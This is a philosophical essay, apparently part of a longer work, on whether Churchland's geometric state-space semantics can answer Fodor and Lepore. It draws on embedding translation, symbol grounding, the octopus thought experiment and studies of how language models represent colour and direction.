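This is the task ABSURDIST performed with fifteen points, but on a far larger scale and with real differences between the spaces instead of tiny random shifts. The result makes Fodor and Lepore's claim that nobody can compare concepts across different spaces very hard to maintain. In *mini-vec2vec* (2025), Guy Dar notes that vec2vec is unstable and needs a lot of computation, and he gets comparable results from a much simpler procedure that ends in a single linear transformation. If a linear transformation is enough, the models' spaces are even more alike than the success of vec2vec suggested.

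But most of the models were similar in size and design, and had been trained on large amounts of web text to place passages with similar meanings close together. Translation worked less well for CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. So the experiment shows that similar training produces similar geometries, which is a weaker claim than that all models share a universal geometry.

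Earlier work on translation shows that matching can fail when the spaces are less alike. In 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić examined a method that matched word vectors in two languages without a dictionary. It translated about 82 per cent of the test words correctly from English into Spanish, but none into Estonian. It also performed poorly when the texts in the two languages came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. When the researchers gave it words spelled the same in both languages as a starting point, the score for Estonian rose to about 31 per cent. People learning to understand each other have many more clues, because they can hear each other's words and see what the words refer to.

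## Whether the same geometry means the same content

In their 1999 paper, Fodor and Lepore suppose for the sake of argument that we can tell when brains of different sizes are in similar states, but they deny that we can tell from this whether the people are thinking similar thoughts. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. In their view, Churchland has instead explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in the same kind of state, which is like explaining how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, or how wooden and plastic pieces can both be pawns. That question comes up for anything people or nature can build in more than one way and has no special connection with meaning.

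Ramalho notes that Churchland never answered these objections, so other philosophers have had to do it for him.

### From brain states to thoughts

Fodor and Lepore are willing to assume physicalism here, but they argue that neither of its usual versions closes the gap for Churchland. According to token physicalism, each individual mental state is an individual brain state. Suppose Ann's thought at noon about rain is a particular burst of activity in her brain. The burst in Ben's brain is a different one, and token physicalism does not determine whether it is also about rain.

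Type physicalism is the stronger view that brain states of the same kind are also mental states of the same kind. It would help show that Ann's and Ben's bursts have the same content if the bursts were brain states of the same kind. But a match between neural spaces with different numbers of dimensions shows only that the bursts have corresponding places in those spaces, and type physicalism does not guarantee that states with corresponding places have the same content.

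Churchland therefore needs the further premise that matching places have matching contents. Fodor and Lepore complain that he gives no argument for it, and they suspect that he overlooked the need for one because he confused neural spaces with semantic ones. They are right that the premise does not follow from physicalism, but Churchland could defend it as a hypothesis about what content is, to be judged by how well it fits particular cases. Physicists accepted that the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules because this explained how gases behave, not because they had deduced it from the general view that everything is physical.

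Fodor and Lepore doubted that kinds of content correspond to kinds of brain state. If they did, thoughts that overlap in content should overlap in the brain. The thought that something is red, the thought that one has decided to paint the cat red, and the thought that red is as far from green as blue is from yellow would all have to include a common state for RED. Fodor and Lepore knew of no case where anyone had found such a state, and they added that connectionist networks were notorious for lacking one. Language models have weakened this point, since a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge can be active in many different sentences. This is only a partial answer, because dictionaries of features that differ in size give different features for the same model.

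### Rocks that are alive

Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to rely on a claim about brains, which they call Q, that if my neural space fits inside yours, my possible brain states are a subset of yours. They call the corresponding claim about concepts R, that if my semantic space fits inside yours, my concepts fit inside yours too. They argue first that R is false, so Q would be no help with meaning even if it were true, and then that Q is also false.

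Fodor and Lepore's example against R is the concept ROCK. One person has only three semantic dimensions, for how hard, how dark and how heavy things are. Another has these three and a fourth for animacy, and she thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. She may also have a dimension for abstractness and think rocks are as abstract as numbers. The first person's space fits inside hers, but it hardly follows that they have similar concepts of a rock.

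Fodor and Lepore conclude that the conditions for having the same concept are non-monotonic, meaning that added information can overturn a similarity that held without it. They ask whether Homer, who knew that water is wet, drinkable and freezes in winter, had the same concept of water as we do. His concept resembled ours in those respects, but ours belongs to a theory with many dimensions that his lacked.

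The ROCK example does refute R, but R may not be what Churchland needs. Neither side put numbers on the example, so the values here are invented. Using only hardness and weight, suppose that one person places ROCK at (9, 8), CHAIR at (7, 6) and TURTLE at (6, 3). A second person agrees and adds ordinary values for animacy, which are 0 for rocks, 0 for chairs and 7 for turtles. A third person also agrees about hardness and weight, but her values for animacy are 9, 0 and 7. The distances are:

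| | No animacy | Ordinary animacy | Living rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock to chair | 2.83 | 2.83 | 9.43 |
| Rock to turtle | 5.83 | 9.11 | 6.16 |
| Chair to turtle | 3.16 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| Correlation with the first person | 1 | 0.75 | −0.89 |

The extra dimension alone reduces the measured similarity only moderately. The belief that rocks are alive reduces it far more, because it makes TURTLE the concept closest to ROCK, when it used to be the furthest away. So by Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the first and third people have very different concepts, as Fodor and Lepore say they do. The example is therefore no objection to a theory that compares all the distances in each person's space.

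Churchland's wording makes his account easier to attack. In a passage quoted by Calvo Garzon, he says that two networks have the same conceptual organisation if their points coincide once we project one network's "space (or relevant subspace)" onto the other's. If hardness and weight make up the relevant subspace, we can ignore animacy, and the first and third people's concepts coincide. To avoid this result, Churchland could require the subspace to contain the points where they actually lie, which would rule out reducing the number of dimensions first. The third person's triangle would then have sides of 6.16, 7.68 and 9.43, and its shape would differ from the first person's. If he allowed the reduction, he would have to explain why animacy is irrelevant to the concept of a rock, and that would bring back the analytic/synthetic distinction.

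As in the Nebraska case, though, a score for whole spaces can hide a large difference in one concept. ROCK is involved in two of the three distances among three concepts, but in only 99 of the 4,950 distances among 100 concepts, or 2 per cent. If someone had strange beliefs only about rocks, the overall correlation would therefore hardly fall.

### A brain that no longer runs away

Fodor and Lepore argue against Q on the grounds that a brain state's function determines what kind of state it is. They imagine a group of neurons with a pattern of activity whose function is to make an animal flee. They then place these neurons in a larger brain, keeping all the connections among them. The same pattern can still occur, but it may no longer make the animal flee, because its effects now depend on the other neurons too. The original neurons may not even form a unit with its own function. On Fodor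 and Lepore's view, the larger brain may therefore contain no state of the original kind.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that two neurons send their activity to an animal's legs, and that the animal runs if the total is above 1. The larger brain adds a third neuron that is always active at a level of 1 and has a connection to the legs with a weight of −1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total, small brain | Total, large brain |
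|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Food | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Nest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The animal with the small brain runs from predators, but the one with the large brain never runs. The third neuron's activity is always the same, so it adds nothing to the distances between the three states. The correlation between the two brains is 1, so the measure that detected the difference over rocks does not detect this one.

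It is less clear whether this matters for meaning. Both animals register the predator, and it seems natural to say that they represent the same thing but act differently. A hiker who freezes in front of a bear still has the concept of a bear. In a footnote, Fodor and Lepore also deny suggesting that content depends on function. The example therefore counts against Churchland only if he makes a state's effects part of its content, as he did in 1993. In his 1998 account, he mentions a state's position and its causes in the environment, but not its effects.

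### Hot and cold

A different problem arises when two geometries match in more than one way. Suppose that an animal represents temperature by the activity of one unit, with hot at −1, neutral at 0 and cold at 1. Hot and cold are each 1 from neutral and 2 from each other. If another animal's states have the same three distances, we can pair hot with hot or hot with cold, and both pairings preserve every distance. So we cannot tell from the geometry alone which state is about heat.

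Churchland's criterion explicitly allows mirror inversion, so he cannot reject the second pairing for reversing the order. But he adds in brackets that we identify corresponding points by the sensory inputs that activate them, which rules the pairing out. This solves the problem, but it relies on what warms or cools the animal and makes no use of the distances.

More symmetrical arrangements allow more pairings. Seven weekdays spaced equally around a circle allow 14 perfect pairings, because we can turn the circle to any of seven positions, with or without flipping it over. Adding points often reduces the number of perfect pairings, provided the points are unevenly spaced. If the animal has a fourth state at −3 for painful heat, the gaps between neighbouring states are 2, 1 and 1. Reversing the order would make them 1, 1 and 2, so only one pairing now works. This is why Churchland could say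 that an irregular solid normally fits another in only one way.

However, a unique pairing does not show that two sets of states are about the same thing. An animal could use another unit to represent sounds, with painfully loud at −3, loud at −1, ordinary at 0 and quiet at 1. The only perfect pairing would then match painful heat with painful noise and cold with quiet. Comparing the animals' whole minds would make such mismatches less likely, since the states for heat and noise would be related differently to other states, such as those for fire and thunder. But to use those relations, we would have to know which states are about fire and thunder.

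### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Calvo Garzon argues that even a rich geometry leaves some choices of translation open. He starts from Quine's story about a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist translates it as "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so the evidence fits "undetached rabbit part" as well. As the alternative to "rabbit", Calvo Garzon prefers "99% undetached rabbit part", because he can use the same construction for cats and everything else.

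Calvo Garzon then imagines networks that read sentences word by word, so that each sentence produces a path of points. One network learns a foreign language in which people use "blanco gavagai" for white rabbits and "blanco gato" for white cats. A second learns English sentences about white rabbits and white cats. A third learns English sentences about white 99% undetached rabbit parts and cat parts. In each network, the word for white has the same relation to the rabbit term as to the cat term. He therefore expects the paths in both English networks to match the foreign ones equally well. He accepts that a mixed translation, with parts of rabbits but whole cats, would probably fail, because "white" would then have a different relation to each. Looking at what causes people to use the words cannot show whether they refer to whole animals or to parts, since rabbits and 99% of rabbits occur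 together.

Churchland replied in correspondence that the strange sentences would add "kinks" and "elbows" to the third network's paths. Calvo Garzon answered that real English contains words such as "undetached" too, so with enough training the second and third networks would have the same vocabulary.

Churchland seems to be right about this. A network that reads one word at a time goes through five points for "There is a white rabbit" and eight for "There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part", and knowing the same words does not make those paths the same length. Calvo Garzon also trained no networks, and he acknowledges that theory alone won't settle the matter.

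But Quine's doubt arises even if we leave a network and its sentences exactly as they are. We can still ask whether its word "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to 99 per cent of each rabbit. If we reinterpret all its words together, the points in its vector space stay where they are, so the distances between them cannot show which interpretation is correct. The same question arises for Fodor's atomism, because when a rabbit causes something, most of that rabbit is usually there to cause it too. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer atomism to Churchland's theory.

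### Learning from different examples

Calvo Garzon's other argument concerns what Fodor and Lepore call collateral information, the things a person knows about dogs that do not seem to be part of the meaning of "dog". A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may both be able to tell dogs from other animals, but they learned to from very different experiences. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks all learned from the same samples, although in different encodings, so the experiments did not test whether different experiences lead to the same geometry.

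Calvo Garzon describes a possible test using a small network that adds two numbers. Each number is between 0 and 0.5 and has one decimal place, so there are 36 possible pairs. Five well-spread pairs, from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), should be enough to teach the network to add. Another network might see 14 pairs, 12 of which have totals between 0.2 and 0.4, and need more examples to learn the same rule. He expects two networks trained on well-spread examples to have similar geometries, and a network trained on bunched examples to have a different one. Shea reports that Calvo Garzon added in 2003 that even presenting the same samples in a different order would almost certainly change the arrangement of points.

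Calvo Garzon reports no experiment that tests these predictions. But two networks can give exactly the same answers without having the same geometry. One network could copy the two numbers to two hidden units and add them at the output. Another could add them at the first hidden unit and leave the second at zero. The inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) are then 0.71 apart in the first network's hidden layer and at the same point in the second's, although both networks output 0.5 for each input. The solution a network learns depends on its starting weights and training as well as its examples.

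Churchland faces a difficult choice about the addition networks. If geometry determines content, the two networks have different concepts even though they give the same answer to every addition problem. If they have the same concepts, something other than the full pattern of distances must determine content.

### Clusters as bearers of content

Some of Churchland's sympathisers therefore claim less for the geometry. They distinguish a content from its vehicle, the physical thing that carries it, as ink on a page carries the meaning of a sentence. According to Shea, Tiffany argues in *Semantics San Diego Style* (1999) that Churchland's theory is best seen as a way of identifying vehicles. On Tiffany's view, we cannot compare the points in two networks until we have labelled them with contents, so the method depends on another theory to explain what gives the points their contents.

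Shea agrees that the geometry identifies vehicles but denies that identifying them requires labels of this kind. A researcher comparing two networks has to know which point sample 17 produced in each, but not whether sample 17 is red. Shea is right, although knowing which sample produced each point already means knowing something about causes outside the network.

Shea set out his own theory in his 2003 thesis, where the vehicles of content are clusters of points. He returned to the question of what carries content in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). He chose clusters mainly because trained networks often handle new samples correctly. If a new sonar echo produces a point in a cluster that formed during training, the later layers process it like the earlier echoes in that cluster. The network gets the answer right because the new echo shares some property with those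 echoes that matters for the task. That property is the cluster's content, provided the samples in other clusters lack it.

In Shea's theory, the distances between points sort them into clusters and limit the contents they can have, because points close together must share a content and points far apart must differ in content. But a cluster's distance from other clusters is not part of its content. Shea can therefore say that the two networks that sorted pictures into categories A, B and C represent the same three categories, even though they arranged the categories in opposite ways. Churchland has to say that their concepts differ. Shea's theory also deals with hot and cold, because the cluster that hot things produce means *hot* whichever end of the line it is on.

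Shea therefore treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure as a strong sufficient condition for having the same content, but denies that it is necessary. It is sufficient only for networks that have learned the same task from the same samples. Without that restriction, the states for painful heat and painful noise would count as having the same content.

He also suggests a test of whether clusters play the role he assigns them. Suppose that a network represents some animals as hairy, docile pets by adding three directions. If we remove the docility component from every activation vector, the network should treat these animals just as it previously treated animals it represented only as hairy pets, and the rest of its performance should hardly change. This test resembles the steering experiments on language models, except that researchers would remove a direction instead of strengthening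 it.

The theory is less convincing where there are no clear clusters. Weekdays arranged around a circle have no natural gaps between groups, and neither do the sums in the addition example. Shea allows for directions as well as clusters, but he admits that many different choices of directions can often account for the same points. The contents he assigns also depend on what the network's outputs represent, which the trainers decided in his examples.

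The theory also loses much of what attracted Churchland to geometry. If distances between clusters are not part of content, the fact that DOG is closer to WOLF than to PROTON reflects how a network organises its concepts but does not help to make DOG the concept it is. Shea suspects that Churchland would be uncomfortable with this. Townsend compares the cluster view with two alternatives. One identifies contents by polytopes (regions with flat sides), and the other bases content on structural resemblance. The structural view is closer to Churchland's because it holds that the arrangement itself helps determine content.

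### What a match between language models shows

Jha and his colleagues translated between embedding models without any paired passages to learn from, which shows that symmetry need not be a serious obstacle in practice. If the spaces had fitted together equally well in several ways, their method would often have chosen the wrong one. The models' spaces are evidently irregular enough for the method to match vectors using distances and other statistical patterns.

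Matching geometry is sometimes good evidence of shared meaning. Suppose someone swapped "hot" and "cold" throughout one model's training text and changed nothing else. The vector for "cold" in that model would sit where "hot" sits in an ordinary model, and a good translator would pair the two. This seems right, because people who wrote about cold ovens and hot snow would mean *hot* by "cold".

A good overall match can hide a difference over one subject, as it did with rocks. Two models may arrange thousands of ordinary passages in nearly the same way but place a few technical terms very differently. They may also use the same arrangement differently. Both might place a question about picking locks close to questions about burglary, but one answers it and the other refuses. As with the two animals and the predator, we would probably say the models represent the question in the same way but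 respond to it differently.

We can match two spaces without learning what either is about. Suppose someone has two dictionaries in languages she doesn't know, each of which defines its words only by other words in the same language. If the definitions in one fit those in the other in exactly one way, she could translate every word from one language into the other, but she still wouldn't know which words were about heat.

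## What connects the vectors with the world

Something outside the two dictionaries must determine what their words are about, and causation is the obvious candidate. As Fodor and Lepore read Churchland in 1999, he had come to accept that the redness dimension of a colour space stands for redness because of its causal links with red things. This answers their earlier question about what the dimensions mean without starting a regress. But if red things can give RED its meaning, they ask, why can't dogs give DOG its meaning? DOG's position among other concepts would then contribute nothing to its meaning, and Churchland's theory would become the same as Fodor's.

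### Causes, position or both

Churchland could become an atomist and hold that causes alone determine what a vector means. He would then have to explain why the concept DOG does not also mean foxes, even though a fox at dusk can cause it. Fodor's proposal, asymmetric dependence, is that foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. If dogs no longer caused DOG, foxes would not cause it either, but dogs would still cause it even if nobody ever mistook a fox for a dog. This correctly excludes foxes from the meaning of DOG, but critics doubt that it explains why one causal link depends on the other. Atomism also implies that "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" have the same content, since the same planet causes both thoughts. Fodor accepted this and held that the two thoughts differ only in the way that two words for the same thing differ.

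Alternatively, Churchland could say that a state's position in the vector space alone determines its content. But then one animal's states for heat would have the same contents as another's states for sound if the two sets had the same arrangement.

A two-factor theory uses both causes and position in the vector space. Causes determine what a concept refers to, and its position relative to other concepts determines how a person thinks of it. The concepts of heat and sound then differ in what causes them, while the concepts of the Morning Star and the Evening Star differ in position. These examples also suggest an answer to Fodor and Lepore. Causes may fix what RED and DOG each refer to, but position can still matter if meaning includes more than reference.

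Nothing in the two-factor theory makes a sentence's inferences fit its truth conditions. In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore asked what would stop a sentence from having the inferences of "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". A brain that learned its concepts by dealing with the world would rarely contain such a mismatch, because the same experiences would shape both factors. But a two-factor theorist still has to say what the mismatched sentence would mean.

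The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Churchland's 2012 book *Plato's Camera* criticizes him for overlooking two-factor theories. He argues against philosophers who think causes alone determine content, but many think causes are only one factor. The reviewers add that two-factor theorists could use his activation spaces to explain what carries content and how a concept gets its role.

### The map in the rental car

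In 1998, Churchland in effect held a two-factor theory, explaining a point's content by its causes as well as its position. Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, drops the causes. In the chapter *Neurosemantics*, he treats the points in each activation space as the corners of a solid. He matches two spaces by laying the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other and turning it until the other corners meet, without considering what produced any of the points. He therefore needs another account of how a space represents anything outside the head, and he uses maps to provide one.

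Churchland's example is a rental car with a stored street map and a screen that shows the few blocks around the car. The system uses satellites to locate the car. Suppose a station is 300 metres from a church and 400 metres from a school, and the church and the school are 500 metres apart. If the corresponding distances on the map are 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, the map is accurate about these buildings because it keeps the proportions between the distances. The same map would be just as accurate if the car lost the satellite signal and had to find its position from street signs or magnetic beacons in the road.

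According to Churchland, each activation space in the brain is a map of this kind with many more dimensions. The hidden layer of Cottrell's network is an 80-dimensional map of possible faces, on which similar faces have nearby points. Other groups of neurons map the positions limbs can take or the ways surfaces reflect light. Churchland called this view domain-portrayal semantics. A whole space portrays a whole domain, and a point represents one item only through its place on the map. He does not expect every space to match its domain in the same way, so researchers have to discover how each one does.

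He thinks the car example also refutes causal theories. The same satellite signal could drive a street map in a car, a map of peaks and broadcast towers in a news helicopter, or a map of sewers in a maintenance helicopter. If external causes fixed meaning, he argues, all three displays would mean only that the vehicle was at a certain position relative to the satellites. This works against a theory on which meaning depends only on the current signal. A more careful causal theorist could say that the sewer map is about sewers because somebody measured the sewers before drawing it.

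Churchland's other argument is that no law of nature mentions socks, and their effects on the eye overlap with those of slippers, mittens and tea cosies. To recognize socks reliably, a child has to combine many individually unreliable clues, which requires knowing a lot about socks and how they differ from other things. Churchland's slogan is "No Representation Without at least Some Comprehension". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Fodor needs only a reliable causal connection between socks and the concept SOCK. Other representations can help produce this connection without contributing to what SOCK means, much as a telescope helps an astronomer see a moon without being part of the moon. This reply seems right, since a child may need to know about socks to have the concept, but it doesn't follow that this knowledge gives the concept its content.

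The map theory explains mistakes better. A car's navigation map may be wrong, for instance because it leaves out a road, or it may be right but show the car in the wrong place, such as on San Diego's Coronado Bridge when the car is really in La Jolla. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk makes the second kind of mistake. Her map of animals is fine, but the poor light has put her at the wrong point on it. Churchland doesn't have to explain why that point doesn't also mean foxes, since on his theory its meaning doesn't depend on its causes. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth makes the first kind of mistake, because her map of the heavens is faulty and better eyesight would not correct it.

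### Which city the map shows

Mistakes in the map itself raise a harder question. Suppose the church and the school are 6 centimetres apart on the map instead of 5. The map is then wrong about our city but accurate about any town where the three distances are 300, 400 and 600 metres. To call it a bad map of our city rather than a good map of such a town, we must already know which place it is supposed to show.

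We ordinarily know which place a map shows because surveyors measured the place, or because people intend to use the map there. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so its trail doesn't depict him, even if the likeness is good. Churchland could reply that a map shows whatever it fits best. A map with thousands of streets is unlikely to fit a second city by accident, and a few errors would not make it fit another city better. But a badly mistaken theory may fit nothing well, or may fit something that the person who holds it has never heard of. The best-fit view also wrongly implies that the ant's trail depicts Churchill.

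Matches are also too easy to find if any relation can count. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that a collection with enough members can have any structure if we are free to choose the relations among them. A spoon, a stamp and the Moon form a "3, 4, 5 triangle" if we assign those numbers to the three pairs of objects. Churchland must therefore count only relations that are real independently of the map, such as how alike two faces are.

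Some philosophers also require that a representation be used for something. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a match between its own parts and some domain to accomplish a task. The rental car's map would then be about San Diego because the driver uses it to get around the city. This repair is sensible, but it depends on causal connections between the map, the driver and the city, and Churchland wanted to keep such connections out of his account of meaning. Artiga also doubts that the idea of structural representation can play the role recent philosophers have given it, however they interpret it.

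Churchland accepts part of this. Fujiwara (2022) notes in *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* that Churchland offers his theory as an account of sense, or how a concept presents things, and does not think sense alone determines what the concept refers to. So in his view, a concept's position in the vector space fixes its meaning, and something else fixes its reference. If causes fix reference, his view differs from a two-factor theory mainly in calling only one of the factors "meaning".

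Fujiwara argues that the map theory leaves out too much even as an account of how people understand things. Two visitors to an aquarium might see an animal swimming on its back. Their spaces for aquatic animals have the same shape, and both recognize a horseshoe crab. One can explain what she sees because she knows that horseshoe crabs swim upside down, but the other cannot get this fact from his concept. Churchland treats theories as activation spaces and compares them by their shape, so on his account the visitors have the same theory, even though only one can use it to explain what they see.

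A defender might look for a direction in the shared space that corresponds to how an animal holds its body when it swims. But if body position correlates with the animal's centre of gravity, the same direction could represent either. Fujiwara also considers adding connections with other spaces, such as one for ways of swimming. This seems more promising, but Churchland would then have to say which connections contribute to meaning. One visitor may fear horseshoe crabs and another may eat them, and neither fact obviously belongs to a theory of aquatic animals.

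Colour raises a different problem for Churchland, who treats the space of colour-sensitive neurons as a map of how surfaces reflect light. In *Prospects for Naturalizing Color*, Isaac (2008) objects that context affects colour vision, which complicates this account. For example, a grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, so the same surface can produce two different points in the space. Either one of the points is a mistake, or the map represents something more complicated than the surface.

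### The octopus and the dictionary

Models that learn only from text are a hard case for causal theories, because the things their words refer to, such as dogs, have never affected them directly. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, and he called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about language models. Replacing symbols with vectors doesn't seem to help, since a vector related only to other vectors still isn't connected to anything in the world.

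The best-known case against the models is a story Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller hold that its messages mean nothing, because meaning connects words with what a speaker intends to communicate, and nobody can recover those intentions from the words alone. They predicted that the octopus would fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière tell the story without that prediction. In their version, the islanders may never notice the change, and the question is whether the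 octopus's messages mean anything even if they don't notice.

"Grounding" has several uses in this debate, which they separate as follows:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the concept DOG with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the image of a dog |
| Relational | Other concepts, such as PET and FURRY |
| Communicative | Another speaker's concept, as the two work out what they mean |
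| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect a representation with more representations, which leaves unexplained what those are about. Relational grounding is the closest to Churchland's theory. They object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and that we can't tell from coherence which of them fits our world.

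Coelho Mollo and Millière group sights and sounds with words, which may seem odd. To make this plausible, they imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network learns from millions of these lifelong recordings by predicting the next few seconds. It would connect the word "dog" with barking and the look of fur, but it would still have only recordings, just as a language model has only text. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

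In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning requires reference. They argue that it comes largely from conceptual role, meaning the relations among a system's internal states. To find out whether a model has meanings, we should therefore examine how its states are related, since we cannot learn this from its design or training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the view with concepts such as JUSTICE, PRIME NUMBER and QUARK, which nobody acquires by perceiving examples.

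Piantadosi and Hill therefore hold that position in the vector space, rather than causal connections to the world, determines meaning. Their view is most convincing for logical words. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that relations may be all there is to the meaning of "and" or "or", which don't refer to anything. This slightly weakens Fodor and Lepore's dilemma, because a theory can treat "or" differently from "red" without being arbitrary. But DOG is much more like RED than like OR, so Fodor and Lepore's original question remains.

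### Colours and compass points from text

The map theory can apply to a text-trained model only if the model's vectors bear some resemblance to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested for such a resemblance in 2022, in an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. They gave language models a few colour names with their RGB codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce, each from 0 to 255, so that red is (255, 0, 0). They then gave the models new colour names and asked for the codes.

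The score depended on how close the answers were to the true codes. If a model answered (0, 240, 250) for cyan, whose true code is (0, 255, 255), its answer would be √(15² + 5²), or about 16, from cyan and about 430 from red. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, did well on names that were not among its examples.

Patel and Pavlick also tested models on directions. They built small grids of text characters in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". After seeing a few labeled grids, a model had to label new ones, including some for directions missing from the examples. GPT-3 could do this, with understandable errors, but the smaller models could not.

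The model even succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole world. After a quarter turn clockwise, "north" goes with a mark on the right of the grid and "south" with a mark on the left. A model that had only memorized the usual layout would get this wrong. To get it right, a model has to keep the relations among the directions while changing the position each one goes with.

This is good evidence that a model can learn the structure of a domain from text. But the rotated worlds also suggest that the structure doesn't determine which direction is north, since GPT-3 could use the same relations with either layout. The examples in the prompt determined the direction. Those examples and the colour codes were also text, so the experiment connected one part of language with another. It can't show that "red" in GPT-3 refers to a colour and not just to a place in a system of words and numbers.

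Other researchers compared internal vectors with the world more directly. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and his colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words in language models resembled CIELAB, a colour space whose distances are meant to reflect how different colours look to people. That year, Bastien Liétard and his colleagues tried to use the vectors for cities and countries to predict their coordinates, and to tell which countries share a border. Every model they tested did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The arrangements of cities, stars and colours that researchers found in language models in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with these results.

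In 2023 Jiaang Li, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Anders Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. A linear transformation could convert vectors from one kind of network into vectors for the other, and larger networks matched better. Jack Merullo and his colleagues found that similar transformations from an image network into a language model often let the language model write accurate captions. But Gröger and colleagues' correction suggests that the networks match in which items are close neighbours, but not in the distances between items.

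The match between text and world also has a causal explanation. People write about Lyon and Marseille together partly because the cities are in the same country, and about red and orange together partly because they look alike. The world affects what people write, which in turn affects the vectors, so a language model is more like the surveyors' map than the ant's trail. The results are therefore not evidence that a vector's position can give it meaning without causal links to the world.

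### Reference through other speakers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a match in structure can contribute to reference but cannot create it. They say reference also requires a causal connection that carries information about a thing, and a history that gives the system the function of representing that thing correctly. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function. A neuron that evolved to detect edges misrepresents when it responds and no edge is present.

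They argue that language models have the causal connection through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think and talk about it because we learned the word from others, who may have learned it from others too. On their account, a language model is one more link in this chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from. The same review cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

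The history is harder to supply, because a model is first trained only to predict the next word, and a false sentence can be an excellent prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and training makes highly ranked answers more likely. They conclude that the model acquires the function of saying true things, so a false answer counts as misrepresentation. They think that examples in a prompt can also give a model such a function for a short time, as in the colour experiment.

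A weakness of the argument is that raters reward what they believe, and they can be wrong. A model that learns to repeat a popular mistake has done what the training rewarded, so its function may be to satisfy the raters rather than to describe the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that the instructions asked for truth and that the raters were an imperfect way of checking it. But then the content of the model's states depends on what its trainers intended, when the aim was to find meaning that didn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. Raters also judge whole answers in a language they already understand, so the argument needs a further step to get from a true answer to what any one vector represents.

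Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions how much such grounding would achieve, since Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether a grounded model understands anything. Grounding would still matter a good deal to the dispute with Fodor and Lepore, because Churchland and his critics disagree about what gives a state its content, and a state might have content in a system that understands very little.

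Coelho Mollo and Millière side mostly with Fodor on the original dilemma, since they think causes and history are essential even for a system that has never encountered a dog. Bender and Koller also deny that position in the vector space is enough, but they think a speaker's intention is what is missing. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models have become more multimodal since 2023 and are now more often part of systems that use tools. They had argued that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Tools may matter more, because a model that runs a program or moves a robot arm can fail even when every rater approves of what it said.

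## Whether similar meanings can do the work of shared meanings

Fodor and Lepore argued in 1999 that measuring how similar two people's concepts are would be of little use, even if Churchland could do it and causes connected those concepts with the right things in the world. They held that a theory of meaning should give sentences the right truth conditions, explain how the meanings of words combine, identify what good translations preserve, and support explanations of people's actions by their beliefs and desires. In their view, similarity of meaning would probably meet none of these requirements, even if sameness of meaning could meet them all.

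### Nearly dead is not dead

Fodor and Lepore's example for truth conditions is the sentence "Nixon is dead". Any acceptable theory should imply that it is true if Nixon is dead and false if he isn't. A theory that relies on sameness pairs "Nixon" with Nixon and "is dead" with the property of being dead. Nobody had written out a similarity theory in this detail, so they guess how one would go:

1. A similarity theory pairs "is dead" with a range of properties that are all similar to being dead.
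2. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead.
3. So the theory makes "Nixon is dead" true when Nixon is comatose on his deathbed.
4. But he is then still alive, so the theory gives the sentence the wrong truth conditions.

Settling for rough truth doesn't help. A dog resembles a cat in many ways, but calling it a cat isn't even roughly true.

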